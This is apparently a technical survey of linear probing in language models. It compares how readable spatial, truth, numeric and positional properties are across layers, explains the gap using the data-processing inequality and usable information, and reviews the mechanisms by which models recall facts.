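In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table" to test whether a language model represents where objects are. They drew the objects from a list of 61 everyday items, fitted linear probes on some of them and tested the probes on the others. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which has 28 blocks, the probes identified the spatial relation with high accuracy at every layer above the third, including an accuracy of 1.00 at layers 8, 16 and 24.

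This plateau is by far the earliest in these studies, probably because the sentence states the answer. Attention only has to carry the word "above" into the vector at "table", and a probe can then succeed by detecting which word it was. Working out an Othello board takes many dependent steps, and recalling where a stadium is requires information the prompt does not contain.

Once accuracy is perfect, the curve can't show further changes, but the representation may still be developing. Tehenan and colleagues compared the directions for opposite relations, which would be exact opposites in an ideal map. In a space reduced to a few principal components, "above" and "below" were 43 degrees from opposite at layer 8 and 12 degrees at layer 24. In the full activation space, they were 58 and 63 degrees from opposite at those layers, so the improvement depends on using the smaller space. The layer-by-layer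 results stop at layer 24, four blocks before the output.

### Truth and numeric quantities

Work on truth and related properties more often finds a peak than a plateau. A survey by Lee and colleagues lists Marks and Tegmark's study of true and false statements among those that found the clearest linear separation at intermediate layers. It also describes a 2025 study by Agarwal, Navani and Barez of truthfulness, hallucination, refusal, sycophancy, persuasion and pessimism. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction to change the output) both worked best at layer 15, just past the middle. Studies of sentiment and of toxic language also found a peak in the middle layers, followed by a decline toward the output.

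These peaks are at about the same depth as the start of Gurnee and Tegmark's plateau, but the curves may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Several of the studies combine probe accuracy with the effect of steering, and steering can fail near the output for reasons unrelated to whether a property is readable. For example, no later blocks can act on a change to the last layer. The survey lists why linear representations are stronger in the middle layers as an unsolved problem, since the theoretical arguments it reviews for linear representation apply only to the last layer.

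There is less evidence on how the readability of numeric quantities changes with depth. Heinzerling and Inui, with El-Shangiti and others, reported in 2025 that language models compare numeric properties in linear subspaces, and Bhatia and colleagues cite this as evidence that ordered quantities are roughly linearly decodable. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a number that appears nowhere in the text, the length of the answer a model is about to write. On ordinary questions, a linear probe at the end of the prompt had 0.57 to 0.88 times the error of always guessing the median length. When the prompt asked the model to count down from a given number, which fixes the length, the error with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about 5 tokens instead of 150.

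Merzouk and colleagues joined the vectors from all the layers into one before fitting the probe, so these scores do not form a layer curve. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the joined vector has 135,168 numbers, 4,096 from each of 33 vectors. The probe can use every layer, so we cannot tell from its score which layer made the length readable.

### Do the curves level off in the middle?

The table below compares the curves. Layer 0 is the token embedding, except in the results from Bhatia and colleagues, which keep their original layer numbering.

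| Study | Model and number of blocks | What the probe predicts | Where the score levels off or peaks | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama-2, 32 to 80; Pythia | Recalled coordinates and dates | Levels off at about half depth | Plateau, shown only as plotted curves |
| Godey and colleagues | Ten or more families, up to Llama-2 | Recalled coordinates | Not reported | Last layer generally best |
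| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 28 to 80 | Log distance between years | Rises in early layers | Sharp fall |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 28 to 80 | Reference distance between years | Peaks in later layers | Near its peak |
| Li and colleagues | Larger Llama 3, 32 and 80 | Both distances | Reference distance catches up late | Both readable |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Qwen 3, layers 0 to 27 | Year in a date | No scores by layer; paths straighten between 14 and 21 | Not reported |
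| Nanda and colleagues | OthelloGPT, 8 | Mine, yours or empty | Errors fall until layer 7 | Tiny fall, 99.6% to 99.5% |
| Nanda and colleagues | OthelloGPT, 8 | Discs just flipped | Peaks at layer 6 | Small fall |
| Tehenan and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 28 | Relation stated in the sentence | High above layer 3 | Not reported after layer 24 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, in Lee and colleagues | 28 layers | Truthfulness and five other traits | Peaks at layer 15 | Below the peak |
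| Merzouk and colleagues | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Remaining answer length | Not measurable, as layers are joined | Not measurable |

The early rise appears in every study that follows a property from the first layers on, except for the black-and-white Othello probe, which stops improving after one block. Leveling off around the middle layers is much less common. That pattern holds best for recalled facts, including in Chen and colleagues' DeBERTa-v2 curve, but even for recalled facts, Godey and colleagues' results suggest a slow climb rather than a flat line.

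Recalled facts, states built up from the context and truth become readable at different depths. The depth varies more among context states than between context states and recalled facts. A relation stated in the sentence is readable after about 11% of the blocks, while the error in reading an Othello board keeps falling until 88%. Plausibly, the depth depends more on how much computation the information requires than on whether it comes from the prompt or from memory. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, including the model, the token position and the score. Accuracy on a few categories reaches its ceiling sooner than R² on a continuous quantity, because a classifier only has to put an example on the right side of a boundary. This difference alone could explain part of the gap between object relations and latitude.

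### Does model size move the leveling-off point?

In the Llama-2 models, the plateau seems to start at about the same relative depth at every size, so larger models take more blocks to reach it. The pattern was different in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which describes models with one to eight blocks trained on Othello. Probe accuracy at a given layer was similar regardless of how many blocks the model had.

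If that pattern holds at every layer, accuracy depends on the number of blocks that have run, not the fraction of the model. A four-block model would then end with the accuracy that an eight-block model reaches at layer 4, about 98.3% in the figures of Nanda and colleagues. Its curve would still be rising at the output, with no plateau.

The two results may be compatible. The Othello models differ only in the number of blocks and attention heads, and they all compute the same board from the same moves. A larger Llama-2 model also has longer vectors and stores more facts, and it could spread the recall of those facts over more layers. The rise would then take more layers even if the task needed no more steps. To separate the effect of depth from these other differences, researchers would need language models that differ only in depth, with a score for every layer.

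Size can also change which properties a model represents. Among the Llama 3 models that Li and colleagues studied, the reference distance between years was as readable as log distance only in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The smaller models have no comparable plateau for such a property, so it makes little sense to ask whether size shifts the plateau.

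## How can a deeper layer reveal more than the words that went in?

The tokens of "Fenway Park" are the model's only input. Each block computes its output from the previous block's output and from weights that stay fixed after training. Layer 16 is therefore a fixed function of the name. Yet a linear probe predicts the stadium's latitude much better from layer 16 than from layer 0, so the blocks seem to create information that wasn't in the name.

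### Processing cannot add information

In information theory, mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a latitude Y and some representation X of the name, it is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the latitude before observing X, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the latitude has two equally likely values, H(Y) is 1 bit, and a representation that determines the value has 1 bit of mutual information with the latitude.

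The data-processing inequality puts a limit on what computation can do. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The reason is simple. Anyone who has X can work out t(X), so t(X) cannot reveal anything that X does not. If S(ℓ) stands for the vectors at all token positions after block ℓ, a model with L blocks must satisfy

I(tokens; Y) ≥ I(S(0); Y) ≥ I(S(1); Y) ≥ … ≥ I(S(L); Y)

The hidden state as a whole can therefore lose information about a place as depth increases, but it can never gain any.

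Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that a model probably loses no information about a sentence either. They assumed that it never gives two different sentences the same vector, which is reasonable because there are countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. The vectors then determine the sentence, so the inequality applies in both directions and the vectors carry exactly as much information as the sentence. They concluded that looking for syntax in the vectors of a whole sentence is "nonsensical" by this measure, since the answer is known in advance.

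The name of a place usually determines its location. "Fenway Park" refers to one stadium with one latitude, though names such as City Hall are ambiguous. The mutual information between the whole hidden state and the latitude would therefore start at its maximum and stay there across the layers. Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the latitude is to work out from the name, so the name is fully informative by this measure even for a reader who doesn't know where the place is.

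### What one token can gain from the others

Probes usually read the vector at a single token, and the data processing inequality does not apply to one position on its own. The vector at "Park" starts out the same for Fenway Park and Hyde Park, so when attention brings in information from the earlier tokens, the mutual information between that vector and the place's location rises.

The total information about the prompt in the last token's vector probably stops rising after the first block. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a model that reads from left to right, two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. The proof assumes random starting weights, a finite number of training steps and smooth activation functions. Exceptions exist, but the weights that produce them have probability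 zero.

They also tested trained models. They ran 100,000 prompts through each one and compared the last-token vectors in about 5 billion pairs, counting two vectors as identical if they were closer than 0.000001. No pair was identical in any model or at any layer. The smallest distances were:

| Model | Layer 1 | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
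| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

So after one block, the vector at "Park" already identifies the whole name, and therefore the latitude. In the smallest Llama-2, the probe's score keeps rising for about 15 more blocks, and new information at that position cannot explain the increase.

Deeper layers seem to make information easier to read by moving prompts farther apart. The closest prompts differ by a thousandth of a unit at layer 1 and are hundreds of times farther apart by the last layer. Some of that growth may only reflect longer vectors, since every block adds to the residual stream. Even so, a difference as small as the one at layer 1 is of little use to a linear readout with moderate weights.

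Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the prompts from the vectors, which can take a lot of computation. Their method starts from the first token, runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose vector matches. With the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying the candidates in random order took more than an hour. Because this decoder includes a complete copy of the model, it is far more powerful than a linear formula. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the same problem as having a single correct answer that is hard only to compute efficiently.

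### Information that a limited reader can use

What rises across the layers, then, must be how easily a simple reader can get at the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. They start by choosing a family V of allowed predictors. Each predictor f in V takes X and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of Y. Then

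H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average value of −log f[X](Y) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Y) = the same quantity when f does not see X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the predictor assigns to the true value, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The last line defines usable information as how much X improves prediction when only predictors from V are allowed.

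If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds. With a smaller V, the inequality can fail, so computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power can decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text. A classifier for ordinary text can extract almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with this measure, notes that transforming an input creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

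Linear probes are a special case. Suppose V contains only formulas that predict a bell curve with a fixed width, centered on a linear function of X. If the width is chosen suitably, Xu and colleagues show that usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = R² × (variance of Y)

The variance of the latitudes is the same at every layer because the places are the same. Plotting R² by layer therefore also shows how much linearly usable information each layer contains, up to a constant factor.

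This holds exactly for the best linear formula over all names, but a researcher has only a sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error for linear predictors with weights of limited size. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so using four times as many names halves it. The ridge penalty limits the weights in a similar way. A test R² therefore also depends on how many labeled names the probe needs to find the right formula.

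Pimentel and colleagues met the same limit when they tried to measure mutual information itself. They fitted deep nonlinear probes for parts of speech in 11 languages and compared vectors from BERT with static word embeddings. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot be less informative than the static embeddings, because each one determines its word. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. Even a strong probe had measured how easily the information could be extracted, and they recommended that later work define ease of extraction more carefully.

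### A worked example

Suppose invented place names have two parts, and each part is of type 0 or type 1. Call the types a and b. The latitude of a place is

latitude = 10 + 40 · (a XOR b)

where a XOR b is 1 if the two types differ and 0 if they match. All four combinations are equally common.

| a | b | Latitude | c = max(a + b − 1, 0) | 10 + 40a + 40b − 80c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
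| 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

A linear probe can't predict latitude from a and b. The names' average latitude is 30 whether a is 0 or 1, and the same is true of b. Nonzero weights on a and b can't reduce the error, so the best linear formula always predicts 30 and has an R² of 0.

A single neuron in a feed-forward step can compute the quantity c in the fourth column by adding its inputs, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero (ReLU). With c added to a and b, the linear formula in the last column gives every latitude exactly, so R² is 1.

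In a transformer, the two parts would be separate tokens, and the probe would read the vector at the second one.

| Stage at the second token | What the vector contains | Mutual information with latitude | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | b | 0 bits | 0 |
| After the attention step | a and b | 1 bit | 0 |
| After the feed-forward step | a, b and c | 1 bit | 1 |

The attention step provides all the information but leaves the probe's score at 0, and the feed-forward step then raises the score to 1 without adding any information. By Xu and colleagues' measure, linearly usable information rises from 0 to 400, the variance of the latitudes.

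The probe succeeds partly because the block adds c to the residual stream and leaves a and b in place. A probe given only c would get an R² of one third, because c identifies only one of the two combinations at latitude 10.

A nonlinear probe could compute c itself and would score 1 right after the attention step. The depth at which a property seems to appear therefore depends on the probe as well as the model. Real curves are much smoother than this one, probably because they average over names whose properties become readable at different layers.

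### Joining the pieces of a name

Researchers have a fairly detailed hypothesis about how the blocks process a real name. A tokenizer cuts the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and none of these pieces has much to do with athletics. Early blocks therefore first have to combine them at the last token, a step that Gurnee and Tegmark call "detokenizing".

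In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) measured how little the pieces contribute in a GPT-2 model (48 blocks, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 blocks, 6 billion parameters). They applied the model's unembedding matrix to a vector and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The "attributes rate" is the share of those tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words.

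The best single token embedding from a name had an average rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. Averaging the embeddings of all the name's tokens gave only 4.1% and 11.5%. At the name's last token, the rate rose with depth to nearly 50%, well above the rate at its first token or at the token after the name.

### Looking up facts in the weights

The Wikipedia words do not occur in the prompt, so the rise to nearly 50% must have another source. Geva and colleagues call the process behind this rise subject enrichment. For "Sukarno", the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens after block 40 of GPT-2 include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". For "Joe Montana", the top tokens after block 22 of GPT-J include "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The vector at the end of a name seems to collect many associations, some of them only roughly right.

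Feed-forward steps are the natural place for the stored associations. With x for the incoming vector, a feed-forward step computes

m = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x)

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each row of W₁ works like a pattern, and its neuron responds strongly when x matches it. The corresponding column of W₂ is what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. Geva and other colleagues described this structure in 2021 as a memory made of keys and values. The neuron c in the worked example is a memory with one entry. It responds to a single combination of name parts, and the probe turns that response into a correction of −80 degrees. Real neurons must each serve many names, so a real lookup spreads over many neurons and probably over several blocks.

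Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already traced recall to feed-forward steps in the middle layers. They disturbed the tokens of a subject so that the model lost the right answer, then restored the hidden vectors piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Geva and colleagues instead set the output of either the attention steps or the feed-forward steps to zero at the last token of the name, for ten blocks in a row, and measured how far the attributes rate fell. They found that the early feed-forward steps were the main source of enrichment.

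The two results place the lookup at somewhat different depths, perhaps because the experiments measure different things. Restoring a vector shows where the model holds enough information to answer one particular question, while removing updates shows which steps built up the broad set of associations. Both results are consistent with a probe score that rises through the early and middle blocks.

The attributes rate fits the layer curve less well. Geva and colleagues found that it keeps increasing throughout the layers, while the performance of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes levels off about halfway. This may be because a probe learns new weights at every layer, whereas the attributes rate always uses the unembedding matrix, which suits vectors near the output. A vector from the middle of the model could hold the same associations in a form that this matrix translates poorly, and the rate would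 then keep rising even after the model had finished the lookup.

### Moving the answer to the end of the prompt

In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the model predicts the answer at the last token, "by", but the enriched vector is at "Music". Only attention can move information between positions. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked the last token from attending to the subject in a window of 9 blocks for GPT-2 and 5 for GPT-J, and moved the window through the layers. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model had answered correctly.

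Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper blocks cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which state the relation ("is owned by"), cut the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect came from earlier blocks. So the last token first receives information about the relation and then facts about the subject. In about 70% of the predictions, attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) extracted the answer from the subject's vector. These heads often stored pairs of subjects and attributes in their weights. Later studies have looked for heads that do this for dates.

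A layer curve for a bare name does not include this last step, because no question follows "Fenway Park" and the probe never reads a later token. The step could still explain why the curve stops rising. Later tokens read facts from the name in the middle and upper blocks, so a fact added to the name after that would come too late for them to use. Training would then do little to make the model keep adding facts to the name in its last blocks. Geva and colleagues did not test this explanation.

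### How well the account has held up

The evidence for subject enrichment comes from two models that were already old in 2023, and only from facts that those models got right. This selection matters for geography, because the lists of places contain many names that the models probably have no facts about. If a lookup finds nothing, the vector doesn't change, so the curve for those names should stay low at every layer.

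Work from 2025 also shows that a model can recall a fact that a linear reader cannot extract from the subject's vector. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and others took a subject's vector at a middle layer of GPT-J or OLMo 7B and looked for one linear formula that turned it into the final vector of the related object. They found such formulas for relations whose two members often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. According to an earlier study by Hernandez and others, models learn both kinds of relation well. Whether a linear reader can extract a fact the model has learned therefore depends partly on frequency in the training text. This fits the finding by Godey and colleagues that probe errors tend to be smaller in countries that the training text names often.

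Other researchers have fitted the steps into a general account of what happens at each depth. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four stages of inference:

- In detokenization, the model combines neighboring tokens.
- In feature engineering, it builds up properties of the things mentioned.
- In prediction ensembling, it turns those properties into candidates for the next token.
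- In residual sharpening, it removes what no longer helps the prediction.

The layer curve would rise during the first two stages, and a plateau at half depth would mean that the model has moved on to computing its next word. In 2026, Kervadec and colleagues measured how much computation different parts of recent language models contribute. Their results agree with the later part of this account. They found that the late layers gradually refine the output, and that attention heads produce most of those layers' effect.

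Stages like these are descriptions that are hard to check in a model trained on ordinary text. Nobody has written down the correct procedure for getting from "Fenway Park" to a latitude of 42.3 degrees, so researchers cannot compare what a block computes with what it should compute.

### A case where the right computation is known

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) avoided this problem by using an artificial language. A small grammar generates each sentence in three rounds, starting from one of 8 symbols. Each round replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, and the last round produces the tokens, so a sentence has between 8 and 27 of them. The symbols from the first two rounds remain hidden. The model receives every token except the last, which it has to predict.

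The grammar's rules are drawn at random. Of the 512 possible groups of three symbols, 128 are allowed at each level, and each allowed group has exactly one parent symbol. Finding a hidden symbol therefore means looking up a group in a table that the model can have learned only from examples. This is like recalling a place from the pieces of its name, except that here Parley has the whole table.

The hidden symbols also illustrate the data-processing argument. Once the shape of the tree is known, the tokens determine the symbols above them, and with these settings a sentence almost never has two possible shapes. Nearly all the information is therefore in the tokens from the start, so a rising probe score means that the symbols are becoming easier to extract.

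The best possible procedure for predicting the missing token is the inside–outside algorithm, which dates from 1979. Its inside pass works up from the tokens to calculate which hidden symbols could have produced each stretch of the sentence. Its outside pass works back down, using the larger context to determine the missing token and rule out groupings that looked right only locally. A model that follows this procedure should work out the hidden symbols before it finishes the prediction.

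Parley trained GPT-2-style models with 6 and 12 blocks and fitted linear probes at every layer, each on 32,768 sentences. The test sentences all had 27 tokens and a tree that splits three ways at every node. This tree shape occurs about once in 8,000 training sentences, so the model could not rely on memorized examples. The probes predicted three hidden symbols, each at the last token of the span it covers, just as a geographic probe is applied to the last token of a name.

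| Tokens the symbol covers | Token the probe reads | Training step by which it is readable | Where it is readable, 6 blocks | Where it is readable, 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 24 | 24 | 16,384 | By layer 3 | By layer 6 |
| 19 to 21 | 21 | 262,144 | By layer 3 | By layer 6 |
| 1 to 9 | 9 | 2,097,152 | Around layer 3 | Around layer 6 |

Each training step is that of the saved model representing that stage of learning. The symbol for tokens 1 to 9 is the most abstract of the three, since the model has to find three other symbols before it can look this one up, and it is the last to appear in training. All three probes reach their final accuracy by the middle layer and stay there. Gurnee and Tegmark reported a curve of the same shape for places and dates.

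A second set of probes predicts the missing token from the last token of the prompt. The error of these probes keeps falling through the second half of the blocks until it reaches the theoretical minimum. The model therefore keeps computing after the plateau at token 9, but at a different token and on a different quantity.

Both models solve the same task, and the most abstract symbol emerges at about half depth in each, so the 12-block model takes roughly twice as many blocks to get there. This supports comparing models by relative depth, at least here. In the Othello models, by contrast, accuracy after a given block was about the same whatever the total number of blocks. Training may spread a computation over the available blocks, as long as there are enough. A 3-block model never reached the theoretical minimum, even with wider vectors and about 10 million training steps, and Parley conjectures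 that the task needs at least four blocks.

The division between the two halves of the network depends on the task, and it disappeared when Parley gave the same kind of network a simpler task with a grammar of the same size. Parley trained a 3-block model only on sentences in which every symbol has three branches, so the model had no tree shape to work out and no need for a separate outside pass. Probes at the last token could read the best prediction possible with one level of rules after the first block, with two levels after the second, and with all three after the third.

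These models are far smaller than Llama-2, their language has only 8 words, and Parley trained them only on the last token of each sentence, while a language model learns from every token. Parley also did not change any activations, which would have directly tested whether the model uses the directions that the probes found. But the order in which the symbols appear matches the drops in the model's error, so the model probably uses the symbols in some form.

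## Does accuracy hold or fall in the last layers, and why?

In Parley's models, probe scores for hidden symbols stayed flat from the middle layer to the output. In some studies of ordinary language models, probes get worse over the last part of the network, while in others they are most accurate just before the output.

### Why a plateau is the default

Write u(k) for what block k adds to the residual stream at one token. The vector after the last block, L, is then

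h(L) = h(ℓ) + u(ℓ+1) + … + u(L)

Suppose that a probe with weights w predicts latitude well at layer ℓ. The same weights applied to the last layer would predict

w·h(L) = w·h(ℓ) + w·(u(ℓ+1) + … + u(L))

The prediction for Fenway Park changes only by the last term, the part of the later updates that points along w. That part is usually small because two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so less than 2% of the length of an unrelated update falls along w.

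Researchers also refit the probe at every layer, which makes it even harder for later blocks to lower its accuracy. If those blocks change the vector only linearly, then h(L) = (I + M)h(ℓ) for some matrix M. As long as I + M has an inverse, a probe at layer L with weights ((I + M)ᵀ)⁻¹w makes exactly the same predictions as a probe at layer ℓ with weights w. Later blocks can therefore rotate or stretch the direction that encodes latitude without lowering R², apart from small effects of the ridge penalty.

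A real fall in accuracy has two basic kinds of cause. A later block can add an update that cancels the latitude signal, as Elhage and colleagues suspected some components do with earlier contributions. Or later blocks can add something to the same direction that varies from name to name and is unrelated to latitude. If this addition has v times the variance of the latitude signal, and the probe has no other information about latitude, the best possible R² drops from 1 to 1/(1 + v). An addition with a ninth of the signal's variance lowers R² to 0.9, and one with equal variance lowers it to 0.5.

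Swamping is harder than this formula suggests, because the probe can often estimate the addition another way and subtract it. A feed-forward neuron always writes along one fixed direction, and most of that direction usually lies outside w, so the probe can measure the neuron's activity there. The subtraction is imperfect because a block normally has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' outputs overlap.

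Nikolaou and colleagues could still recover the name from the vectors after either kind of damage, so a falling curve means only that the property has become harder to read linearly.

### A fall in spatial puzzles

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, reported a clear late fall for spatial labels. They wrote three kinds of puzzles in English, Chinese and Arabic:

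- Relational puzzles give a chain of statements such as "A is left of B" and ask how two objects relate when no single statement connects them. The probe predicts the three-dimensional offset between the two.
- Orientation puzzles list a series of turns and ask for the final heading, which the probe predicts as a direction.
- Program puzzles start at the point (0, 0, 0), list moves, reflections, rotations and changes of scale, and ask for the final position. The probe predicts its coordinates.

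These labels can be worked out from the prompt alone, unlike the latitude of Fenway Park. Each kind has 2,000 training puzzles and 200 test puzzles per language. The model answers by picking an option with a single token.

An and colleagues fitted linear probes to the layers of Qwen2.5-7B (base and instruction-tuned) and Llama-3-8B (instruction-tuned). The table gives the best score over all layers, as a range across the three languages.

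| Model | Relational: best R² | At layer | Program: best R² | At layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.254 to 0.382 | 22 to 25 | 0.347 to 0.394 | 24 to 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.243 to 0.366 | 19 to 20 | 0.402 to 0.457 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.172 to 0.305 | 31 | 0.156 to 0.168 | 31 |

R² for orientation was about zero at every layer. For the other two kinds of spatial information, An and colleagues describe a peak in the intermediate layers and then a sharp decline toward the output. They conclude that the model builds spatial information partway through and does not preserve it. The peaks come later than "intermediate" might suggest, at a relative depth of about 0.7 to 0.8 in the instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks and Qwen2.5-7B has 28). Gurnee and Tegmark's curves level off well before that.

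Several details weaken this evidence. An and colleagues' text puts the peak for program puzzles at an R² of about 0.25 near layer 16, but their table gives 0.402 at layer 20 for the same model. Their plot caption and discussion agree with the higher figure, so the text is probably wrong. A bigger problem is that the base model's peak is listed at layer 31, while the layers of Qwen2.5-7B run from 0 to 28. Layer 31 would be the last block of a 32-block model numbered from zero, such as Llama-3-8B, so it may be a labeling error. If it stands for the last layer, the base model shows no late fall, which contradicts the claim that the decline appears in every model. The Chinese and Arabic results for program puzzles are also identical to the last digit in two of the three models, which looks like a copying error.

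The scores are also low. At an R² of 0.4, the typical error is still 77% of the error from always guessing the mean. With 2,000 training puzzles and 4,096 weights per coordinate in Llama-3-8B, such scores depend heavily on the method used to limit overfitting, and the amount of overfitting can differ between layers.

In one experiment on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, An and colleagues ran program puzzles and replaced the activations at one layer with those for a different spatial state. The model's answers shifted toward the substituted path. The effect was strongest at layers 14 to 18 and minimal at the final layers.

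This result is consistent with the model using the spatial state in its middle layers, slightly before the state becomes most readable at layer 20. The weak effect in the last layers is less informative about readability, because few blocks remain to act on a late change and the model may already have chosen its option.

In the other experiment, An and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features, and deleted the features most closely tied to space. Accuracy fell by 14.5% on program puzzles and by 29% on orientation puzzles, while deleting unrelated features did almost nothing. The orientation figure is hard to interpret. Accuracy on those puzzles was at most 28% before the deletion, so the drop must be relative, from about 56 correct answers in 200 to about 40. They describe performance on these puzzles as near chance, and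 they could not decode heading with their probes.

### A fall when the label is a position in the prompt

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, found that accuracy fell in the late layers of many more models, though for a label unrelated to geography. They gave models long prompts containing the answer. One task had 35 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. The other had 13 documents, one of which answered a question. At every layer, a linear classifier predicted the answer's position from the representation of the prompt's last token. It chose among 11 positions in the first task and 7 in the second, so chance accuracy was 9.1% and 14.3%.

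Across 21 models tested on both tasks, the classifier was most accurate before the output layer in all 42 model-task combinations, and in 35 of them accuracy peaked in the middle third of the network's depth. Only 12 of the 42 combinations involve transformers. The others involve state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text from token to token and don't use attention, and hybrids of the two designs. Nine of the 12 transformer peaks lie in the middle third.

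| Transformer | Blocks | Key–value task: best (layer) | Key–value task: last layer | Document task: best (layer) | Document task: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 24 | 89.7% (12) | 62.1% | 65.0% (9) | 29.3% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 32 | 82.1% (16) | 61.1% | 73.4% (13) | 38.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 99.3% (10) | 82.8% | 62.9% (9) | 39.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 99.8% (15) | 85.9% | 63.9% (11) | 45.1% |
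| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 100.0% (10) | 99.8% | 75.8% (15) | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 100.0% (45) | 99.7% | 82.0% (55) | 77.0% |

The size of the drop is more informative than how many curves peak before the last layer. If accuracy were flat over the last 20 layers, measurement error would decide which layer scored best, and it would be the last layer only about one time in 20. So even a plateau will usually peak before the last layer. On the key–value task, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B lose 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points after their peaks, which is essentially a plateau. The four smaller transformers lose 14 to 28 points on the same task, which is a real fall. On the document task every transformer loses accuracy, but Qwen2.5-32B loses only 4.9 points while Llama-3.1-8B loses 23.9.

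Some of the drop may also come from the final rescaling step, which divides each vector by a measure of its own size. In models that have this step, Hoang and colleagues took their last vector after it, so the rescaling affects only the last point on the curve.

Accuracy more likely falls because of the label itself, the position of the right pair. The model needs this position to fetch the value but not afterward, because the task doesn't require it to output the position. A place's coordinates may remain useful, because the text after a name can depend on where the place is, so this fall does not tell us what to expect for latitude.

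### Where error is lowest near the output

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, found the opposite for locations in Los Angeles and London. They paired descriptions from Airbnb listings, such as "three blocks from the nearest beach", with the listings' coordinates, giving more than 220,000 pairs per city. They then fine-tuned three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, to write such a description for a given location. Different versions received the location as ordinary text, a grid cell, a short code or a continuous vector.

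For the probe, Chu and colleagues reversed the task and asked the model for the latitude and longitude of a described spot. They began the model's answer with the description followed by "is at". At five layers of each model, they read the vector just before the coordinates would appear and fitted a small neural network to predict the coordinates from it. In most settings, the error fell substantially toward the later layers and reached its minimum near the final one.

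This is good evidence that location can remain readable at the end of a large model, but it differs from Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment in ways that all favor the late layers:

- The probe is nonlinear. Chu and colleagues chose it in order to measure how much geographic information each layer holds, regardless of whether a linear formula could extract it. A late change from linear to nonlinear form would not show up in their curve.
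- Fine-tuning had taught the models about these particular listings. All the tuned models had lower errors than the same models without tuning, which Chu and colleagues found knew little about the listed locations.
- They split the pairs at random between fitting and testing the probe, and one listing can produce several descriptions. Descriptions of a single apartment could therefore land on both sides, and a probe could place the test description by recognizing the listing. Gurnee and Tegmark kept related places together to avoid this.
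- Five layers are a coarse sample. A short fall between two of them would go unnoticed.

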